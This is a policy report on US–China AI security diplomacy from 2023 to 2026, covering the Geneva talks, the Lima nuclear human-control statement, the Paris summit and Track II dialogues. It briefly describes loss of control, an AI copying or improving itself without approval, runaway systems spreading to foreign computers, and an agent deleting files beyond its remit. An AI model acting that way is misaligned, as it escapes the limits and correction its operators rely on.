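# US–China talks and public disputes over AI security, 2023 to 2026

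## The two governments, their talks and the terms they use

The United States and China host most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Since 2023 their governments have discussed the technology's dangers behind closed doors while accusing and restricting each other in public. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" copying of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Later that month, officials of the two countries held an AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When the plan became known in July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that the dialogue would be the first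 under the Trump administration.

Whether promises made in the closed talks can survive the public disputes depends partly on who in the talks had the power to commit their government, and on the wording each side recorded afterwards.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, serving officials meet on their governments' instructions, and only they can make commitments for those governments. Track II talks bring together experts and former officials, who can speak freely because their governments can disown whatever they propose. In Track 1.5 talks, outside experts meet serving officials who attend in a private capacity. Those officials can hear a proposal and try out a reply without making either government policy.

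In October 2025, former officials, academics and industry figures from both countries met in Beijing for an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue. Their four days of off-the-record discussion on chips, AI and mobile networks produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They asked their governments to open talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that work in both countries. They also called for a separate dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside the limits its operators set, in a way they cannot readily stop. Another proposal was that neither country should mount cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. The participants described official contacts at the time as "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically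 constrained", and hoped that Track II would prepare the ground for Track 1.5 and then for Track I.

In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Beijing group had asked for much the same thing a year earlier, but government staff could easily have arrived at the idea themselves. The AI agreements that the two governments announced in September 2026 did not include the proposed ban on attacking data centres.

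### Two accounts of one meeting

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, and the other government does not approve its wording. Each side picks the items that help it with its own audience, so two readouts of the same meeting rarely match. In a joint statement, both governments must accept every sentence.

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the two governments' accounts differed on whether they mentioned AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) records. Bessent had already mentioned the dialogue and the ministry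 was confirming his remarks, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), so the White House's omission did not hide a disagreement. The White House also left out an agreement to pursue reciprocal tariff cuts, which China's commerce ministry had announced, as the risk consultancy RANE (2026) noted.

In September the two governments disagreed over what to call their AI dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, but the administration uses the term to mean AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super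 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to adopt the term. But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, continued to use "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House and Xinhua both described a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round by or in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

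The two governments' accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ in a more important way. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Chinese readout in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout contains no military clause and attributes the call to Xi alone. Bessent may well be describing a real exchange that Beijing chose not to publish, but the military agreement is an American claim until Beijing confirms it. The incident channel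 is an established fact because both governments announced it.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

In English-language AI policy, "safety" usually means preventing harm from a system's own failures, such as an AI agent deleting files that nobody told it to touch. "Security" means preventing misuse, theft and attack, such as a criminal using a model to write malicious software or a spy stealing the model. Mandarin uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both.

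The Track II participants in Beijing warned that *anquan* "does not map cleanly" onto American talk of AI security, which they described as centring on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. This American usage itself mixes safety with security, since loss of control is a failure of the system and belongs under safety. *Anquan* also covers matters that Americans would put under neither heading. Under a Chinese technical standard on the *anquan* of generative AI, for example, testers look for bias, privacy violations and politically forbidden content.

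If two delegations accept a sentence promising cooperation on AI *anquan*, the American translator may write "AI safety", and American officials may expect to compare tests for loss of control. Chinese officials can in good faith read the same promise as covering content control or protection against foreign attack, and can press for progress there. American officials who would gladly discuss accidents also have good reason to avoid discussing security, because explaining how a laboratory protects its models would help a rival steal them.

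Analysts disagree about how much common ground the shared vocabulary represents. A Chinese pledge, released in Chinese and English, proposed a system for testing AI models to guarantee what the English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took it as evidence of a surprising consensus between developers in the two countries. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese political language, welcomed dialogue but cautioned that the search for agreement should not obscure how differently China views AI and its strategic importance. Negotiators can reduce the problem by listing events instead of abstractions, since a phrase like "a model has copied itself to an outside server" translates well enough.

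### Who speaks for each government

On the American side, the White House publishes the summit fact sheets and makes the final decisions. It is also one of the accusers in the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the White House science office issued a memorandum alleging "industrial-scale campaigns", mostly from China, to distil American models.

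The Treasury leads the talks for the United States. Treasury Secretary Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). A finance minister is an odd choice for a discussion of AI accidents, but the two governments placed their AI dialogue inside an existing mechanism for trade consultations. The State Department, which would normally run such diplomacy, has an interest in the talks but does not lead them.

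The Commerce Department has two conflicting roles. It administers export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, and on 16 November it further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, whose staff are obvious candidates to compare testing methods with Chinese counterparts. Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, but played them down after Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported.

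China's foreign ministry announces what the presidents have agreed and sets the political line. The commerce ministry runs the trade consultations, so its spokesman announced September's AI dialogue. Much of the domestic regulatory authority rests with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online content and AI services, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

China's body for technical exchanges is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to study and test advanced models (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Its website says it represents China in dialogue with "AI security" institutions, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's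 new AI safety institute?* Its English name uses "Safety", but both words translate *anquan*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment but point to substantial challenges at home.

It is hard to name an office in either capital that could both understand a warning about a runaway AI system and respond on behalf of the state. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Department of Energy, and finds that none is clearly responsible for either evaluating models or conducting diplomacy with China. An executive order of June 2026 did not settle the matter. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)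 presents the order as a measure for cyber defence and American leadership, and Asia Society considers the model evaluations that it began voluntary, contested and incomplete. Beijing has no agency with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models, the most capable of their time.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between the two countries' best systems may be larger than the gap between their released models.

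The gap in chips is longer. Bessent said in November that the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own, though this was a politician's estimate, made while defending American policy. The most advanced chip they could buy under licence was the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range, and they had ordered few. Despite inferior hardware, Chinese developers have evidently stayed within months of the leaders.

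The American lead in AI affects what each government is willing to sign. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. China has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. But because the lead is a matter of months, a dangerous ability in an American model will probably soon appear in a Chinese one, and if that model is open-weight, anyone could then have it.

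### Dangers that both governments face

The two governments' interests overlap most on preventing biological misuse of AI, because neither gains if more people can make biological weapons. AI could lower the technical barriers to making one, and according to a text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, small groups or even individuals might gain abilities once confined to advanced state laboratories.

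Cyberattacks are a more awkward subject because each country regards the other as an attacker. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. But both governments have an interest in keeping such tools from criminals, and in not mistaking attacks by criminals or runaway programs for attacks by a state. The Tsinghua text makes the second point, that amid deep mistrust one side could easily mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation.

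Loss of control over an AI system would begin as a domestic accident and become international once the system reached computers abroad. The other country would see only an intrusion from its rival's territory. A military accident would pose the same difficulty, but with weapons involved. Xiao argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as systems grow more autonomous and opaque. That ambiguity is the main argument for a direct line between the two governments, since the government whose system failed is best placed to explain what happened.

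### A scale of joint commitments

"Cooperation on AI safety" can mean anything from a sentence in a communiqué to inspections of data centres. The scale below sorts commitments by how much each government must do and reveal.

| Commitment | What each government undertakes | US–China position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | To uphold a principle, with no set action | Both have endorsed human control of AI, in different words |
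| Exchange | To share views or methods at agreed meetings | AI dialogue open; exchange on model testing planned |
| Notification | To warn the other of certain events | Incident channel agreed; triggering events not public |
| Unverified limit | To refrain from a stated act, on its word alone | None that both governments confirm |
| Verified limit | To refrain, and to let the other check | None |

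A shared statement requires almost nothing of either government and reveals nothing. Notification requires more, because a government that reports an incident admits to a rival that something has gone wrong in its own laboratories or armed forces. Diplomats count such duties among confidence-building measures, limited steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding without restricting what either side may build. Their value depends on the detail, and a precise duty to notify could be worth more than a vague limit from further down the table. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

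The military agreement that Bessent described would be an unverified limit if China confirmed it, but the published Chinese wording supports only a shared statement. A verified limit would require a way for each government to check that the other is keeping its word. This would be very hard because a country under attack cannot tell from the missile whether an officer or a program gave the order.

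## The first official talks, 2023 to 2024

The United States and China first endorsed the same text on AI risk in the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union published it on 1 November 2023, the opening day of a British summit at Bletchley Park (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on safety, but the declaration set no tasks or deadlines.

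On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies backed joint work on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, Singapore and OpenAI among the participants. It lists no Chinese ministry or company, although China had joined the statement of principle.

Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. They agreed to set up government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). They also agreed to curb fentanyl and resume military-to-military communications, as Chalfant (2023) reported in *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*.

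In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said he believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely thought AI required some cooperation. But he said they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time.

### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The first meeting took six months to arrange. On 14 May 2024, roughly nine officials from each country talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

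Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House readout. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to a translation of the Chinese readout by the newsletter Geopolitechs. His team came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

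Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and were not seeking any particular result. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) quotes them ruling out joint research and adding that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies included the export controls on advanced chips.

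The day before the talks, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a wider agenda than the US government had, covering the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last phrase left room for export controls, and the difference between the two agendas was an early sign of trouble. A Carnegie Endowment specialist argued in Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* that Beijing also wanted to improve its reputation as a responsible power willing to lead on international governance.

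Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He said they were also less convinced than the Americans that companies would soon build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, so loss of control seemed remote from the way China was using AI.

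Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the second explanation. He pointed out that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely and complain of having too little computing power to keep up. He thinks China had fallen behind, not chosen a different goal. If Sullivan is right, the Chinese position could change as the models became more alarming, but if Remler is right, the delegates may have understood the danger and played it down because they had come to talk about chips. Both men worked for the American side, and no named Chinese participant has supported either explanation.

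The two governments published separate summaries the next day. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the American spokeswoman did not explain what misuse was meant. The American summary does not mention chips or export controls.

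In its summary, China described the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive" and said the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI. It also recorded its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", as translated in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs translated the same passage more mildly, as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure". According to the Chinese text, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks and recommitted to what the presidents had agreed. Neither summary gives a date for another round.

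### Was Geneva a failure?

Ryan Hass, who worked on China at the White House and now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He considered it "diplomatically unprepared" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. But China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of preparation. The two accounts could both be true if the diplomats spent most of that time agreeing to meet and too little on agreeing what to discuss.

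Others blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also call the meeting a mismatch in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and want each country to pair senior officials with real specialists next time.

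Judging by the published delegation lists, this explanation seems a little too simple. Chhabra and Center were themselves national security and foreign policy officials, and several of the Chinese agencies regulate AI. The lists name only agencies and leaders, so Singer may still be right about the other attendees. But a Chinese engineer would also have protested about chips if ordered to, and the Americans had orders not to discuss them.

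In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan conceded that the meeting produced no significant results. He argued that holding it at all was an important step, and that the delegations did identify critical risks that needed more work. American officials had said beforehand that they were not seeking deliverables, so the lack of an agreement was not a failure by their own standard. A fairer criticism is that the meeting included little of the discussion of technical risk that they had wanted.

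In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel writes that the two governments started a lower-level working group in 2024 on nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders order and direct the use of nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the group grew out of the Geneva talks. Its subject was narrow and did not involve chips.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

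The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both later listed this among their achievements.

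The United States and China gave up little by supporting the two resolutions. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and neither text required either country to disclose anything, stop any activity or warn the other. Because more than a hundred other countries supported each resolution, refusing would have drawn more attention than signing on.

Backing the Chinese text was perhaps a small concession by the Americans. China wants the United Nations to lead in governing AI, and that could sideline the United States, as Keaten and Chan observed. But the resolution dealt with training and technical assistance, and did not settle who would write the rules.

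### Lima and the control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The table compares the statements about AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

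| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use" them | The presidents "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use" them |
| AI risks and safety | They affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety | No such clause |
| Military AI | They stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | No such clause |
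| International cooperation | They affirmed the need to improve it and to promote "AI for good for all" | They affirmed the need to enhance it and to promote "AI for good for all" |

The sentence on nuclear weapons is identical in the two English texts except for the verb, so negotiators had almost certainly agreed on its wording. The change from "affirmed" to "stressed" has no obvious practical meaning. The missing clauses matter more, because an American who cites Lima as a Chinese promise of prudence in military AI can rely only on the American readout.

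Both governments placed the sentence in a passage about AI, which makes its intention fairly clear. But it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", so someone reading it alone could think it was about military discipline.

Sullivan told reporters that day that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. The long-term danger he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field.

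#### What the statement commits anyone to

The presidents agreed that there is a "need" to maintain human control, which states a shared belief but does not commit either country to act. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping people in charge. In their view, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

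The Lima wording also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and it does not define human control. If software interprets radar data as a missile attack and recommends a counterattack, a leader could approve it two minutes later with no independent way to judge the warning. That would satisfy this requirement because a human made the decision. The wording does not apply to conventional weapons, even though an autonomous drone or a cyberattack could start the crisis that leads to a nuclear decision.

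American policy already went further than the Lima statement. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least some of the warning and analysis that the Lima statement leaves out. The statement therefore required nothing new of the United States, and it gave neither government a way to verify the other's compliance.

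#### Why so short a sentence took so long

Sullivan wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are wary of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would put some distance between China and Moscow. At the White House briefing in Lima, a reporter said China had recently refused to sign a text on AI and nuclear launches from a meeting in Seoul. Asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan said only that the two countries had no such agreement at Woodside and now had one.

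China had been unresponsive on other nuclear questions. In November 2023 American officials proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and steps to avoid collisions and misunderstandings in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that they had received no "substantive response" by May 2024. At the time, the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and expected it to have 1,000 by 2030.

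In June 2024 Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, suggested that Beijing would refuse to discuss limiting the growth of its nuclear arsenal but might discuss AI in nuclear command (The Washington Times, 2024). He turned out to be right, as China later accepted a statement on human control that did not limit the number of its warheads or require it to reveal where they were. China probably accepted the statement because it required so little, so the acceptance is only limited evidence that China would agree to stricter restraints.

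Still, the negotiation showed that the two governments could agree on a sentence about a shared danger while their dispute over chips continued. Xi objected to American export controls at the same Lima meeting, and Biden defended them. The same dispute had dominated the discussion in Geneva.

### What the unofficial talks contributed

Experts had discussed human control of nuclear weapons for years before the presidents endorsed it. In October 2019, Brookings and CISS, the security research centre at Tsinghua University, opened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation helped to pay for it and that the teams met in neutral countries.

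The participants soon found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they compiled a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Members of both delegations also wrote together about military AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection to which Sisson contributed. Two of the Chinese participants, Xiao and Zhu, recall in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions moved "haltingly" between 2019 and 2024 as the strategic rivalry worsened.

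R. David Edelman, an American participant who had worked in government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* that such meetings are useful because officials do not have time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study of each question, but outsiders do.

Another unofficial series of talks, whose American members included the retired general Jack Shanahan, examined the practical difficulties in more detail. Participants played out scenarios between invented countries. In one, a weapon kills a foreign pilot because of a fault in its algorithm, and the country responsible has to convince the other that it meant no harm. A former senior American official recounts in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that the participants concluded nobody would believe this without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and openness. The group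 later drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Its American members briefed the Pentagon before a round in Thailand that took place at about the same time as the Geneva talks.

One participant in that series told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of Woodside, because officials needed time to get comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. Former officials passed on what they heard by talking to old colleagues, sometimes "over a beer". The participant's claim is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and was praising a process they took part in.

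The International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together leading computer scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The scientists first met in Britain in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and called for joint work on safety.

In Beijing in March 2024, scientists including prominent Chinese researchers proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One would bar a system from copying or improving itself without human approval, and another would bar it from helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed these dangers in Geneva two months later. Chinese scientists had taken loss of control seriously, in Beijing and in writing, but their government's diplomats had not made it a negotiating priority.

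Experts who discuss dangerous AI abilities in detail at such talks may reveal how far their own country's systems have advanced, as the American think tank IAPS warned in *Topics for Track IIs*.

#### From an unofficial proposal to the presidents' sentence

Human control over nuclear launch is the clearest case of an idea from these meetings reaching an official text. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on it in their own discussions. In January 2025, Brookings announced with pride that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima (Brookings, 2025).

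The order of events fits that account but does not establish that the experts caused the result. Washington did not need a think tank to suggest human control in 2024. The United States had made it its own policy by 2022, and in May 2024 American officials were publicly urging China and Russia to make a matching statement, as Liang and Kuramitsu report.

If the dialogue made a difference that year, it was more likely in Beijing than in Washington. Chinese experts had examined the principle with Americans for some time and could tell their officials that it was not a trap. That reassurance would have been useful, given the suspicion Sullivan describes. Sullivan himself credits the long official negotiation, and says Track II is valuable but cannot replace direct talks between governments.

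### Why there was no second round

China has often suspended talks with the United States in protest. After the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, it halted discussions on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, as Kimmel recalls. The AI dialogue ended more quietly, and not because of any comparable crisis.

The reasons for the first months of silence are partly inferred. The Americans had refused to bargain over export controls, and Singer confirms that they rejected a "chips for safety" deal, in which China would have strengthened its AI safety rules in return for easier access to advanced chips. A second session on the same terms would have offered Beijing only more American warnings about dangers it considered remote.

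Chinese leaders were also in less of a hurry. The American election was less than six months after Geneva, so they had good reason to wait for the result. Analysts at RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, warned soon after the meeting that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the general state of relations. The officials who might have organised another round also had to finish the nuclear sentence, which was more promising.

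After the election, the decision passed to Trump's team. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he answered. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming officials to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more "laissez-faire" view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested". Trump's team left the dialogue dormant until the spring of 2026.

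## Refused statements and a walkout at international meetings, February 2025 to February 2026

American and Chinese officials had no regular bilateral meeting on AI while the Geneva dialogue was inactive. They still met at conferences hosted by others, where each side had foreign governments and companies to win over. The first was the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office.

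### The dinner at the Élysée

On the first evening, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a dinner for visiting leaders at the Élysée Palace. The guests included US Vice President JD Vance and Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. Vance left early, but published accounts disagree about when.

The more detailed account comes from Dominique Seux of the newspaper Les Echos, reportedly the only French journalist at the dinner. Vance left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN", according to Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, which relays a report in The Telegraph. Seux said Vance clearly took the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism". But according to an analysis of the summit published by Worldcrunch, Vance left just before Zhang took the floor. The analysis gives no source for this.

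Zhang's speech could have provoked Vance only if he left after it began. If he left earlier, he either wanted to avoid hearing Zhang or had an unrelated reason to go. At the dinner, a Chinese official could criticise Washington simply by praising trade and the United Nations, because Trump had just raised tariffs on Chinese goods and had announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. China's retaliatory tariffs took effect the same day.

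Seux was there, so his account deserves more weight than an unsourced sentence. But he could only see Vance leave and had to guess why, and his account reached Harici's readers third-hand.

The reporters travelling with Vance were outside the dinner. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025*, recorded that Vance's motorcade arrived at 8:26 pm for an "informal working dinner". Sanger signed off for the night at 9:11 pm without giving a departure time. According to the same notes, Vance had landed in Paris with his wife and children at 8:52 that morning and was due to address the summit the next day, which could also explain an early exit.

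The following afternoon, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Vance that the dinner had been "a very good get together". Vance replied that it was "very nice", according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* (Sanger, 2025). The remark is weak evidence, because Vance was unlikely to complain about Macron's hospitality in front of journalists. His office appears never to have publicly explained the departure.

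### Vance's speech and the Paris statement

Vance spoke the next morning, after Macron and Modi, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, which Adamson and Madhani (2025) described as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. He said the United States planned to dominate the technology from chips to language models. Sanger noted that Vance did not discuss guardrails against abuse of AI.

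Vance also warned about China several times without naming it. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and told other governments that partnerships with authoritarian regimes would not benefit them in the long run. The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation* also reports a warning to China against using AI to strengthen its hold on power. Macron had said the day before that he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China, so Vance was partly answering his host. His complaint about theft foreshadowed the White House's 2026 accusations over distillation.

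About sixty countries, including China, France and India, endorsed the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They agreed that AI should be open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy. They also wanted to narrow the gap in access between rich and poor countries, keep a few companies from controlling the market, and coordinate better on governance.

The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which suggests that it found the text too weak on danger. Vance's speech, the closest the United States came to an explanation, suggested the opposite objection. Worldcrunch attributed the American refusal partly to vocabulary, since the Trump administration disliked the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", and partly to a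 different view of international cooperation.

In Paris, China endorsed a text on safe and trustworthy AI, while the American vice president declined to make safety his subject. Nine months earlier in Geneva, the Americans had wanted to discuss the technical dangers of AI and the Chinese had wanted to discuss chips. The American position had really changed, because a new administration with different beliefs had taken office. There is less reason to think that China's had, since it had already signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris text committed its signatories to no tests, limits or reporting duties.

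### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Just before the summit, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio had a more substantial argument about safety on a panel in Paris. Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, was the founding chair of Tsinghua's CISS, which had run the Track II dialogue with Brookings. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had led an international report on AI safety by 96 experts.

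Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document. She said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she also teased him about the name "AI Safety Institute". She said China had called its own body, the research network CnAISDA, a "Development and Safety Network" to emphasise collaboration. Britain and the United States soon dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute within days, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

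Their main disagreement was over open-source AI. Fu argued that when everyone can see how a system works, more people can find and fix its faults, and that the secrecy of the large American companies "makes people nervous". Bengio objected that openness also helps criminals misuse the technology. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently startled the industry with a cheap and powerful model, and Bengio conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in it than in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

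Both points are sound and apply to different dangers. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for flaws, but its developer cannot recall it once a criminal has downloaded it. Fu's argument also suited Chinese industry, which was giving its best models away while the leading American companies kept theirs closed.

The BBC described the exchanges as heated and presented them as a symbol of global rivalry, but Bengio does not represent the United States, and Fu was not simply defending China. She said Chinese developers moved faster than Western ones but their work was "full of problems". She also regretted that US–China relations were "falling in the wrong direction" just as the science was advancing. Unlike the governments in Paris, the two discussed a safety question and each gave some ground, despite the teasing.

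### Rival plans in Shanghai and New York

In July 2025 the two governments published competing plans three days apart. The White House released its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July. The plan proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

On 26 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He listed the short supply of chips among the obstacles to the spread of AI, but did not name the United States, whose export controls were restricting that supply.

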